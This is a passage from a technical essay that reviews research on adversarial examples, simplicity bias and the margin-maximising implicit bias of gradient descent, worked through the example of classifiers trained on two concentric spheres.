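The theorem applies only to models that make some errors on the sphere. If E is empty, there is no nearest error and so no distance to bound. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) makes this explicit for the same two spheres. A classifier that puts the boundary at length 1.15 classifies every point correctly, even after the point is moved by less than 0.15. No classifier can do better, since the spheres are 0.3 apart. The paper applies the isoperimetric argument only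 to classifiers whose error rate is at least some fixed positive amount.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) overlook this condition in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, where they credit the spheres paper with showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. The spheres paper does not show this, and the quadratic network trained on fresh data is a counterexample, because it had no errors anywhere on either sphere.

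Gilmer and colleagues present the theorem as reducing the question of why models are vulnerable to the question of why a small amount of error remains. The second question is the one that matters for whether gradient descent favours the true function, because the architecture could represent a perfect solution, yet training on a million examples did not find it. Geometry explains why the resulting errors were close to most points and why random tests missed them, but it does not explain why training left any errors.

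The counting argument, that so few accurate ellipsoids are perfect, does not fill this gap because it predicts too much failure. If training stopped at any accurate ellipsoid, the run on fresh data should also have ended at an imperfect one, since fifty million points are hardly better than one million at detecting an error rate of 10⁻¹⁸. Yet all 500 coefficients in that run ended inside the allowed interval, so training must have responded to something besides classification errors. The loss is an obvious candidate, because it depends on how confident each answer is, and unequal coefficients make that confidence vary from point to point even when every answer is right.

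A defender of the geometric view could reply that mistakes provide almost no corrective signal in high dimensions, so even a slight disturbance can push coefficients out of the interval and leave them there. That seems right, and it helps to explain why a perfect solution is fragile, but it doesn't explain what causes the disturbance. The run from a perfect start shows that training can cause it, because the coefficients left the interval while the average loss was falling.

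### Results that cover perfect classifiers

Some theorems state that adversarial examples are unavoidable even for a perfect classifier, but these theorems use a different definition of an adversarial example from the spheres theorem. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions that people often confuse. An altered input may count as adversarial because the model misclassifies it, because the model's answer has changed, or because the answer no longer matches the correct label of the original input. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the first definition, which is the one in the spheres theorem. It can have them under the other two, since a small change to the input may carry it across a correctly placed boundary between classes.

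Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use the definition based on the original label. In their simplest result, all the classes lie on one shared sphere of radius 1, and no class is too concentrated in any one region. Let V be the highest density of a class, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere, and draw a random point from that class. The probability that the classifier gets the point wrong, or gives a different label to some point within distance ε of it along the surface, is at least

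1 − V·√(π/8)·e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

For example, suppose two classes each cover half of a sphere in 500 dimensions, so V is 2. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 0.90, so at least about 90% of points are within 0.1 of a point with the other label, even if the classifier is perfect. This is because most of the sphere is near the equator, where the two classes meet.

The result does not carry over to the concentric spheres, where the classes lie on separate surfaces. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for data inside a high-dimensional cube, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The cube theorem requires each class to have a bounded density by volume, but a spherical surface has no volume, so the density is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each input to give the classes some volume. They also list other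 cases their theorems do not cover, such as very concentrated classes and classifiers that can answer "don't know".

One experiment by Shafahi and colleagues bears on whether geometry is enough. They enlarged images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, which increases the dimension but adds no information. They proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged, once the size of the perturbation is scaled with the image. Yet ordinarily trained classifiers became far easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the training process, since the best achievable robustness had not changed. When they also trained on adversarial examples, doubling the width and height of the images doubled the perturbation that the classifiers could tolerate, as the theorem predicts. In this case, a robust function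 was available at every size, but ordinary training did worse at finding it as the dimension grew.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The two have almost the same dimension, 3,136 for the digits and 3,072 for the photographs, but the classifiers for the photographs were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They suspect that the limit itself is worse for the photographs because their classes are more varied and spread out. If so, dimension alone is a poor guide to how vulnerable a classifier has to be.

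Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption about spread on photographs at several resolutions. As resolution increased, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, which is the kind of concentration that makes these guarantees empty. Adversarial examples still became easier to find. The researchers leave open whether the cause is how high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data or some property of the architectures.

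## The view that training favours simple functions, often the true one

Geometry does not explain why the quadratic network reached a perfect solution when it trained on fresh data, but a more optimistic view of training offers an explanation. On this view, simple functions take up far more of a network's parameter space than complicated ones, so training is far more likely to end at a simple function. The rules behind real data are often simple too, so the simple function that fits the data is often the true one. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to fit data with simple functions, under some stated measure of simplicity.

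Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sought to explain why networks generalize at all when they have enough capacity to memorize random labels. They argued that the main reason is a bias towards simple functions, which comes from the parameter-function map rather than from SGD. They granted that the choice of training method can change accuracy by a few percentage points.

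### Why simple functions take up more room

The argument is easiest to follow for computer programs. Suppose that every program is a string of exactly n bits, and that some function needs only K of them. The remaining n − K bits can be anything, because the computer never uses them. Lucius Bushnaq (2025) calls these "garbage bits" in *From SLT to AIT*, a forum post on learning theory. At least 2^(n−K) of the 2^n programs therefore compute that function, a share of at least 2^(−K). A function that needs 10 bits gets at least one program in 1,024, while a function that needs 30 bits may get only about one in a billion. If all programs are equally likely, simple functions therefore get most of the probability.

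Spare hidden units have the same effect in a neural network. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, considered networks in which each weight takes one of Q values, including zero. For example, a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units, one output and no biases has 1,100 weights. It computes a function that needs two hidden units if those units' 20 incoming and 2 outgoing weights have the right values and the other 98 units' outgoing weights are zero. That fixes 120 weights and leaves 980 free. A function that needs 50 hidden units fixes 600 weights and leaves 500 free. If Q is 16, the guaranteed share of weight settings that compute the simpler function is larger by a factor of 16⁴⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁷⁸.

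Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the effect in a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and a yes-or-no output. The 128 possible inputs allow 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3×10³⁸, and the network could express almost all of them. They drew up to 10 billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The function in r-th place had a probability close to 1/(88.7·r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. The most common function appeared about 1% of the time. If all functions were equally likely, its probability would have been about 3×10⁻³⁹. The probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude if the formula holds for every function, but that is an extrapolation, because a sample of 10 billion is too small to measure probabilities much below one in 10 billion.

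They scored each function's complexity by how poorly its list of 128 outputs compresses. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. When they trained the network, its errors on new inputs increased with the complexity of the target. It generalized badly when the target was a random function, so a bias towards simplicity helps only when the target is simple.

### Comparing SGD with random sampling

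None of this shows that SGD finds functions in proportion to their share of parameter space. SGD moves along a path, and some large regions might be hard to reach. Valle Pérez and colleagues first tested this on their seven-input network and found close agreement, with some scatter. They used Adam and another variant of SGD because plain SGD failed to fit the training data.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs and learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. They trained it a million times from random starting points, stopped each run as soon as it classified every training image correctly, and recorded its answers on the same 100 test images. They counted two trained networks as the same function if all 100 answers matched.

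For the comparison, they needed the probability of each set of answers when parameters are random and the network happens to fit the training data. If P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce a function f that fits the data, and P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit, then

probability of f given the data = P(f)/P(S)

Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process because random guessing would take far too long with 10,000 images. A Gaussian process is a formula for the distribution of a random network's outputs, and the formula is exact when the layers are infinitely wide.

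There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but the same few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. For these common functions, the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of less than ten. The 913 functions that appeared under both methods accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling, so SGD did not improve accuracy here. The agreement also held for Adam and other optimizers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a network that classified film reviews, though it was sometimes less close. One optimizer still agreed well with random sampling after 64 further passes through the data with no training errors, so the agreement did not depend on stopping early.

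This is good evidence about average error on these tasks, but the definition of a function is very coarse. The perfect quadratic network and the badly warped one would almost certainly give the same answers on any 100 random points from the two spheres, so they would count as the same function. Even perfect agreement between SGD and sampling would therefore not show whether training tends to find the perfect network or the warped one.

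### Networks found by guessing

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) first showed that bad solutions exist by training small networks to fit 11 examples and deliberately fail on five others. Ordinary SGD does not end at such solutions. To test whether SGD was the reason, they removed the optimizer and guessed random parameters until a network classified all its training examples correctly. With very small training sets, the guessed networks did about as well on new data as networks trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein later traced this result to a crude starting point for SGD.

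Buzaglo and colleagues proved that guessing can generalize. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the true function. Guessing would reach such a network after about 1/p attempts, so the procedure in effect picks from a list of 1/p networks that was fixed before anyone saw the data. A network with an error rate above ε fits N random examples with probability at most e^(−εN). The chance that any bad network on the list fits all N examples is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p, which is small once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε. Their exact condition, for a failure probability of at most δ, is

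N > (ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ))/ε

In the example with 1,100 weights, a true function that needs two hidden units has p of at least 16⁻¹²⁰. About 6,900 examples then guarantee an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If the true function needs 50 units, the guarantee takes about 33,500. The cost depends mostly on the size of the true function, because each spare hidden unit adds just one weight that must be zero. (Nobody could run the procedure, which might need 10¹⁴⁴ guesses. The theorem describes what a typical network that fits the data is like.)

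More recent work shows limits to this explanation. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studied guessing in matrix factorization, where a model multiplies several matrices together to fit partial information about a target matrix. Guessing generalized worse as the matrices became wider, and the paper proves that gradient descent does better in that case. Greater depth improved guessing. The width result agrees with Peleg and Hein's experiments, but in their random networks extra depth hurt generalization. It seems that neither the parameter-function map nor the optimizer fully explains generalization, and that their relative importance depends on the shape of the network.

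### Recovering a low-rank matrix

Matrix factorization is also one of the clearest cases in which gradient descent itself finds a simple target. Simplicity here means low rank, where rank is the number of linearly independent rows in a matrix. In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of a single row.

Suppose a symmetric 2×2 matrix has 1 in its top-left corner and in both off-diagonal places, and its bottom-right entry is unknown. The model computes the matrix as UUᵀ, where U is any 2×2 matrix and Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. The model can fit the known entries equally well with any bottom-right entry of 1 or more. The matrix has rank 1 if that entry is exactly 1, and rank 2 if it is larger.

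Now train U by gradient descent on the squared error, starting with 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At first UUᵀ is nearly zero, so the errors are nearly equal to the known entries themselves, and every small step multiplies U by almost the same matrix:

U ← (I + ηE)U, where E = [1 1; 1 0]

Here I is the identity matrix, η is the step size, and the semicolon separates the rows of E. E stretches one direction, roughly (0.85, 0.53), at a rate of 1.62, and shrinks the perpendicular direction at a rate of 0.62. By the time UUᵀ is large enough to affect the errors, U's component in the second direction is almost zero. The remaining direction then turns towards (1, 1), where the known entries fit exactly. The unknown entry ends within 0.0001 of 1, so training produces almost exactly the rank-1 matrix. This requires a small start, which gives one direction time to outgrow the other before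 the errors disappear.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues conjectured in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) that gradient descent, with a small enough start and small enough steps, should end at the matrix that fits the measurements and has the lowest nuclear norm, a measure of total size that tends to be smallest for low-rank matrices. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing* (2018), Li, Ma and Zhang proved that gradient descent recovers the true matrix when the measurements are suitably random. For a d×d target of rank r that is expressible as UUᵀ, the number of measurements needed grows roughly as d·r², even though the model has d² parameters and could fit the same measurements with many wrong matrices.

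They extended the analysis to networks with one hidden layer of squared activations, similar to the quadratic network trained on the spheres. That network computes ‖W₁x‖², which equals xᵀ(W₁ᵀW₁)x, so it also learns a matrix through its factors. But the sphere corresponds to a multiple of the identity matrix, which weights all 500 directions equally and has full rank. A preference for low rank would therefore pull training away from the sphere, towards networks that ignore some input directions.

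### Learning the signal without the noise

A network that fits every noisy training label has also fitted the noise. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) proved in *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* that training can end without fitting every example, even in a network of unlimited width. In their setting, each label is a number given by a linear function of the input plus random noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, starts with very small weights, and is trained by gradient flow on the squared error.

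Each hidden unit has a direction, given by its incoming weights, and is active only for inputs on one side of the origin. Early in training, the network's output is close to zero, so the units do not affect one another. Their weights stay small for a while, but their directions change quickly. Each unit turns according to an average of label times input over the training points that activate it.

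With few training points, these averages differ a lot from one set of active points to another, and the units can settle in many directions. With many points, the noise mostly cancels and each average is close to its true value. If the inputs are symmetric around the origin, as Boursier and Flammarion assume, and the target is linear, only two directions remain. Units with positive outgoing weights line up close to the true coefficients, and those with negative outgoing weights line up the opposite way.

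From then on, all the units in a group are active for the same training points, so each group behaves like one large unit. The two groups grow until each matches the ordinary least-squares line for its half of the data. At that point the gradient vanishes, so further training changes nothing. Fitting the noise would reduce the training error further, but that would require units that point in other directions, and the network no longer has any.

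The proof requires the number of examples to grow roughly as the cube of the dimension, and inputs to stay away from the boundary between the two halves. The experiments did not impose the second condition. With five input dimensions, networks trained on fewer than about 3,000 examples fitted the noise and did much worse on new data. Above 3,000, they came close to the least-squares line, though a few stray units still fitted some noise. With ten dimensions, the threshold was around 25,000, about eight times higher, as expected from cubic growth. A target made of five ReLUs gave similar results.

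As with the spheres, the same network learns the true function with plenty of data but a different function with less. The mechanism probably does not apply to the spheres, though, because they have no label noise, and the loss of directions is specific to ReLUs, whereas the network that reached a perfect solution used squared activations.

### Inputs that the training data do not cover

All these guarantees concern average error on inputs like those in training. Bushnaq tried to remove that restriction by combining two theories. Singular learning theory describes how a learner's errors depend on the volume of parameter space around a good solution. Algorithmic information theory includes Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every program that could have produced the data and weights each by its simplicity.

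His learner is Bayesian. It starts with all parameter settings in some region equally likely, predicts each label by averaging over them, and shifts weight towards the settings that predicted well. Suppose that a share 2^(−C) of the region computes a good predictor to within a tolerance of ε bits on every possible input. Then over n examples,

total loss in bits ≤ C + nε + the good predictor's own loss

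Every time the learner gives the correct label a probability of one half or less, its loss grows by at least one bit. If the other two terms are negligible and the learner is told the right label after each mistake, it can make at most C such mistakes, however many inputs it sees and even if an adversary chooses them.

This result is much closer to what recovery means for the spheres, but it is about Bayesian learning, and Bushnaq does not claim it for SGD. The difference seems to matter, since Bekasov and Murray's average over plausible weights was much less confident in its worst errors than their average over trained models. The weights in the volume also have to match the true function on all inputs, which may make C very large. Bushnaq doubts that parameter space always favours functions with short programs. He gives polynomials as a likely exception and leaves open which architectures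 would favour such functions. He had put the idea more boldly in slides for a talk. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, includes those slides with criticisms and a warning that they oversimplify.

### When the simplest fit is not the true function

Both x² and x⁴ fit the three points from the parabola equally well. A learner that always picks the lowest degree chooses x² whichever function produced the data, so it is right only if that function was x². Any learner that prefers simple functions finds the true one only when no simpler function fits the data.

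Valle Pérez and colleagues reply that real problems are highly structured, so their true functions should be simple. This is plausible, and networks' success on real data supports it. But for most real data nobody can write down the true function and measure its complexity, so that success has to serve as evidence both that networks favour simple functions and that the true functions are simple.

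In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which the bias hurts performance. A network's activation function strongly influences how simple its typical functions are, so they used an outer round of training to choose one for each task. For image classification, the chosen activation functions were nearly the same as the standard ones, which suggests that the usual bias suits images well. For tables of data, some regression problems, some algorithmic tasks, and data containing an easy but misleading pattern, they found activation functions that favoured more complex functions and performed better. These results make it harder to assume that standard architectures usually favour the true function, though an advocate of simplicity bias can accept them, since nobody expects one preference to suit every task.

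What counts as simple depends on the measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several on their small network, including compressibility, the length of the shortest logical formula, and how easily a change in the input changes the output. The measures correlated with one another and with probability, but they did not always agree, and the researchers leave open which best captures regularity in the real world. For example, one rule answers "yes" when an odd number of the seven inputs are "yes". It is simple by description, since it takes one line of code, but as complex as possible by sensitivity, since changing any single input always changes the answer.

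### How this view reads the spheres

An optimist would treat the online run as the most important result. The rule "add up the squares and compare with a threshold" is very short, and with enough data, training found a version of it that made no errors anywhere on the spheres. On this view, the million-example run produced a warped ellipsoid because it had too little data.

However, the parameter-function map does not favour perfect solutions here. Suppose we draw all 500,000 weights in W₁ independently from a bell curve and adjust only the threshold, so that the average axis coefficient is 0.796. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, the coefficients then range from about 0.07 to 2.3, and about 78% of them lie outside the allowed interval. Yet by the bell-curve estimate, the error rate is only about 1 in 30 million on each sphere. Such a network would usually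 classify a million training examples correctly with no training beyond the choice of threshold, and it would misclassify only one or two of 50 million on average. Guess-and-check would therefore almost always return a badly warped ellipsoid, with either amount of data.

The share of wrong coefficients is close to the 79% given in one of the two accounts of the million-example run. This may be a coincidence, and the trained network's much lower error rate shows that training had made its coefficients very different from this random draw. But if random parameters give a warped ellipsoid even with 50 million examples, the online run's perfect result must be due to how gradient descent responded to the loss.

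That response may not involve a preference for simplicity either. Replacing every axis coefficient of any warped ellipsoid with the average of all 500 turns it into a sphere. On each data sphere, the logit then keeps the same average but no longer varies from point to point. Cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logit, so variation around a given average always increases the expected loss. With unlimited fresh data, the true function therefore had a lower expected loss than its warped rivals, and training did not need a preference for simplicity to favour it. A fixed set of a million points is a harder test of simplicity bias, because a warped ellipsoid that suits those particular points can have a lower training loss than any sphere.

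## The view that training favours something other than the truth

On fresh data from the spheres, the loss favours the true function, but on other data it could just as well lead training to a false one. On the third view, gradient descent favours a particular function, which need not be the true one. Which function it favours depends on the training examples and on how the parameters produce the output. The best-understood example is the maximum-margin solution.

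### A linear classifier that leaves the true rule

Suppose the true rule labels points in the plane by the sign of their first coordinate, and the training set contains (1, 1) with label +1 and (−4, 1) with label −1. A linear classifier gives each point the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the score's sign. At w = (5, 0) it computes the true rule and gets both examples right, with scores of 5 and −20.

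We use the exponential loss e^(−y·score) to simplify the arithmetic; it is almost the same as cross-entropy for confident correct answers. The loss is about 0.0067 on (1, 1) and 0.000000002 on (−4, 1). Each example pulls the weights in the direction y·x, scaled by its loss, so (1, 1) counts about three million times as much as (−4, 1). Gradient descent therefore adds almost equal amounts to w₁ and w₂, and the boundary turns away from the true one.

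As training continues, w grows without limit and its direction approaches (1, 1). The final boundary is 45 degrees from the true one, so it misclassifies a quarter of all directions. But it is farther from the nearest training example than the true boundary is (1.41 versus 1).

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that, on any dataset a linear classifier can separate, the direction of w converges to that of the maximum-margin vector from any starting point, if the steps are small enough. The maximum-margin vector is the shortest w for which y·(w·x) is at least 1 on every example, and here it is (½, ½). The loss never reaches zero, so the scores keep growing, and all but the lowest-scoring examples lose their influence exponentially fast. The examples closest to the boundary then determine its direction. This result depends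 on the exponential tail of the loss, and Vardi notes that losses with a polynomial tail produce a different bias.

If we add the point (1, −1) with label +1, the shortest w that satisfies all three conditions is (1, 0). Gradient descent then converges to the true rule, because the closest examples are now balanced around the first axis. The true rule is the same line in both cases and is no simpler than the false one.

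The direction of the weights converges extremely slowly. Starting from (5, 0) with a step size of 1 and the original two examples, gradient descent turns the weights by 26 of the 45 degrees in a million steps and by 35 in a trillion. The loss is about 5×10⁻⁷ after a million steps. Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps the loss generally shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the error in direction shrinks only like 1/log t. They also stress that adaptive optimizers such as Adam change the bias.

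### Margins in parameter space

The theory extends to homogeneous networks, such as L-layer ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to a unit's input). In a homogeneous network, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Scaling up the parameters therefore enlarges the outputs without changing the network's answers, so a fair comparison requires the normalized margin, which is the smallest y·N(x) on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector.

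Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied what happens once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training answer is right. They proved that under gradient flow a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases from then on. In the limit, the direction of θ satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimize ‖θ‖² subject to y·N(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

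They also proved a version for gradient descent with small steps, provided that the activation is smooth, as squaring is.

The proof smooths the margin by replacing the smallest score with log(1/loss), which is close to it when scores are large. It then splits the motion of θ into growth in length and change in direction. Growth never lowers the smoothed margin, and turning always raises it. Because the margin has an upper limit, there must be times when θ turns very slowly relative to its growth, and at those times θ nearly satisfies the first-order conditions.

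These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Every best solution satisfies them, but other points can too, just as the ground is level at a mountain pass as well as at a summit. The conditions guarantee the best solution for linear classifiers, but for networks they show only that training tends towards wide margins.

The normalized margin of a linear classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. A network's margin is instead normalized using the norm of its parameters, and a network with small parameters may have its boundary very close to the examples. A wide normalized margin can still help. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and found that longer training increased both the normalized margin and the robustness. They sped this up by raising the learning rate as the loss fell, and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

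### Robust networks that training misses

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, found cases where a wide margin in parameter space works against robustness. They studied two-layer ReLU networks with bias terms in the hidden layer only, which keeps the networks homogeneous. The inputs have length √d in d dimensions and are nearly perpendicular to one another.

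In 10,000 dimensions, their simplest example has 10,000 training inputs, each with a different coordinate equal to 100 and the rest equal to zero. Half are labelled +1 and half −1. A network with one hidden unit per input can fit them in at least two ways.

In the robust network, each unit stays off until its coordinate exceeds 50, so small changes to an input cannot switch on any other unit. Changing the answer on a training example takes a perturbation of length at least 50.

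The fragile network has no thresholds, and each unit outputs its coordinate divided by 100 if that coordinate is positive. If an input has label +1, adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the other class makes each of those units contribute −0.0004. These contributions add up to −2, so the output falls from 1 to −1. The perturbation has a length of only 2.8.

Both networks give every training example a score of exactly y, but the fragile one has much smaller parameters. We can rescale each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to minimise the squared parameter norm without changing the function. After this rescaling, the squared norm is about 20,000 for the robust network and 200 for the fragile one. A preference for wide margins in parameter space therefore favours the fragile network.

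Vardi and colleagues proved that something similar holds at every KKT point, regardless of the network's width or starting parameters. They assume that each class makes up at least a fixed share of the m training examples, and that m is at most about d/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two inputs. A single perturbation, subtracted from examples with label +1 and added to the others, then changes the network's answer on every training example. Its length is at most of order √(d/m). If m grows in proportion to d and p stays bounded, the perturbation has bounded length, whereas a robust network tolerates perturbations of length proportional to √d. For random points on a sphere, the theorem allows only about √d/log d examples, and the perturbation has a length of roughly d^(1/4).

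The proof starts from the fact that, at a KKT point, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs. The perturbation is a small multiple of the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Because the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, subtracting the perturbation from an example lowers the input to every hidden unit with a positive output weight and raises the input to every unit with a negative one. The KKT conditions also force every training example's score to equal its label exactly. The units with negative output weights then lower the score by at least 2, which is enough to turn a score of 1 into −1.

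Experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the theorem's limit on m. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the points were within 10% of the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the network's answer on all of these points. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

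The labels in these experiments were random, and the theorem holds for any reasonably balanced labels, so there was no true function for training to recover. The result shows that training favours a less robust way of fitting the examples over a more robust one, which is weaker than showing that it favours a false function.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to that question by using data whose labels follow a rule. The inputs form k clusters, and every point in a cluster has the same label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and the noise around each centre has a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate. Given at least k·(ln d)² training examples, but not an enormous number, every KKT point classifies almost all new points correctly, with high probability. This holds for any network width, so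 the bias prevents harmful overfitting.

The same KKT points are vulnerable to small perturbations. Frei and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden unit per cluster can classify the clusters correctly and tolerate perturbations of length √d/8. Each unit has a threshold that keeps it off for the other clusters. But in the networks that training finds, a single perturbation of length at most of order √(d/k) changes the classification of nearly all new points, provided both classes have a fixed share of the clusters.

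Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparing the networks with a linear classifier that adds up all the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. This classifier responds to small movements along every centre at once. With 100 perpendicular clusters in 10,000 dimensions, a perturbation of length 10 at a cluster centre can bring the classifier's score to zero, though the centres are 141 apart. A network with one thresholded unit per cluster would tolerate a perturbation of length about 50. The proof shows that the trained ReLU networks, though not linear, are sensitive to all the centres in much the same way as the linear classifier.

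Unlike the errors on the spheres, these errors occur at points the data would almost never produce. The noise has a standard deviation of at most 1 in any direction, so a shift of 10 is at least ten standard deviations. The assumptions are also demanding, since with a standard deviation of exactly 1 they allow two clusters only in about 1.4 million dimensions or more. Much less noise makes them far easier to satisfy.

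### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, argued that changing the activation function can steer the same training towards a robust solution. Their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, multiplies a unit's ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. Setting p to 1 gives the usual ReLU. With p = 3, a unit's response to an input 60 degrees from its weights is a quarter of its ReLU value.

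They used clusters like those of Frei and colleagues, with perpendicular centres scaled to length 1, and compared two classifiers. The first averages the centres within each class, and a ReLU network with two units can compute it. The second keeps a separate unit for every cluster and raises each unit's response to the power p. Both are accurate on new data when the noise is small.

Suppose there are 100 clusters, half in each class, and an attacker shifts the centre of a positive cluster by 0.01 against every positive centre and by 0.01 towards every negative one, a total distance of 0.1. In the averaging classifier, the hundred changes add up and the score falls from 1 to 0. With p = 3, the second classifier cubes each response separately, so its positive response is 0.99³, or about 0.97, and its fifty negative responses of 0.01³ total 0.00005. In general, with k clusters, the averaging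 classifier fails at a distance of about 1/√k, while the second tolerates perturbations of up to about 0.71 whatever the value of k.

Min and Vidal proved these facts about classifiers they constructed by hand. They conjecture that gradient flow finds these classifiers, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments. They analysed early training from small weights, on data with one noiseless example per cluster. When p = 1, a positive unit whose direction is close to the average of the positive centres moves closer to that average, but when p is 3 or more, it moves away, and units near an individual centre move towards that centre. In an experiment with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the trained ReLU network came close to the averaging classifier and the network with p = 3 came close to the robust one.

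Higher values of p also made networks more robust on two tasks with real images, one of which was telling odd handwritten digits from even ones. But the hidden units did not learn the individual digits, so the improvement may have a different cause. Very large values of p would prevent training, because units would hardly respond to anything.

Both kinds of network are homogeneous, and in both, gradient flow tends towards wide margins in parameter space. The same bias apparently leads to a fragile function in one architecture and a robust function in the other. This supports the claim that gradient descent does not favour the truth as such, but it also means that a suitable architecture can make it favour the function we want.

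### Ignored features and misleading examples

A network can also learn only part of a rule that the data fully support. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features predict the label, some simpler than others. In one, each input was a handwritten digit joined to a small photograph, and either half was enough to identify the class. The networks relied only on the digit. Replacing the digits with random ones reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling the photographs had almost no effect. The networks therefore labelled the original data correctly, but did not learn a rule that would still work if the digits became unreliable. In other datasets, networks preferred the simpler feature even when it predicted the label less well, which reduced their accuracy on unaltered data too.

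The choice of training examples can also change which function gradient descent favours, even when every label is correct. In *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned With Clean Labels*, Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied networks that process sequences by updating an internal state. They used gradient descent to train a model on labels from a smaller model of the same kind, the teacher. With many training sets, the larger model generalized as the teacher would. But Slutzky and colleagues proved that adding certain examples, also labelled by the teacher, can destroy this generalization. As with the parabola, the extra examples ruled out some wrong models, but here training ended at a remaining model that was worse than the one it reached without them.

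### Networks with an output bias

The theorems showing that training can miss robust networks have little bearing on the spheres. Vardi and colleagues' theorem limits the number of training examples, typically to about four for random directions in 500 dimensions. The quadratic network is also not homogeneous, because its output is w·‖W₁x‖² + b, and multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the first term by c³ but the second by c.

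*The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to networks like this one. In a quasi-homogeneous network, some rescaling of the parameters multiplies the output by a constant, but different parameters may need different factors. For the quadratic network, multiplying b by c and multiplying w and W₁ by c^(1/3) multiplies the output by c. Under gradient flow and some further conditions, training again approaches a KKT point of a margin problem, but the norm in that problem includes only the parameters that scale fastest. One of those conditions is, roughly, that the network cannot separate the data without these parameters.

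Kunin and colleagues showed that this uneven penalty can make a classifier less robust. They considered a linear classifier that separates two balls of radius r, whose centres are on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 1 from it. In one version, each weight is a single parameter. In the other, the weight on the first coordinate is a single parameter, and each of the other weights is a product of several parameters. Both versions can represent the same classifiers, but in the second the penalty applies only to the first weight, so training shrinks that weight and makes the classifier rely as much as possible on the other coordinates. If each centre is at distance 0.5 from the origin in those other coordinates and r is 0.51, the boundary is 0.49 from the balls in the first version and only 0.15 in the second.

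The theorem gives little guidance about the ReLU network trained on the spheres. That network used batch normalization, so the penalty covers only the last layer. Kunin and colleagues proved, for a similar kind of normalization, that the best solutions in a sufficiently expressive network give all training examples of a class the same hidden features. Many different boundaries between the training examples are compatible with this condition.

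### The widest margin on the spheres

In the quadratic network, the output bias b is the parameter that scales fastest. It cannot be dropped, because without it the output has the same sign for every input. The margin problem is therefore to minimise b² while scoring outer training points at least 1 and inner ones at most −1.

Suppose first that every point on both spheres is a training example. Write B for −b, which is positive. In terms of the axis coefficients, the two conditions become

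(1 + 1/B)/R² ≤ α_i ≤ 1 − 1/B

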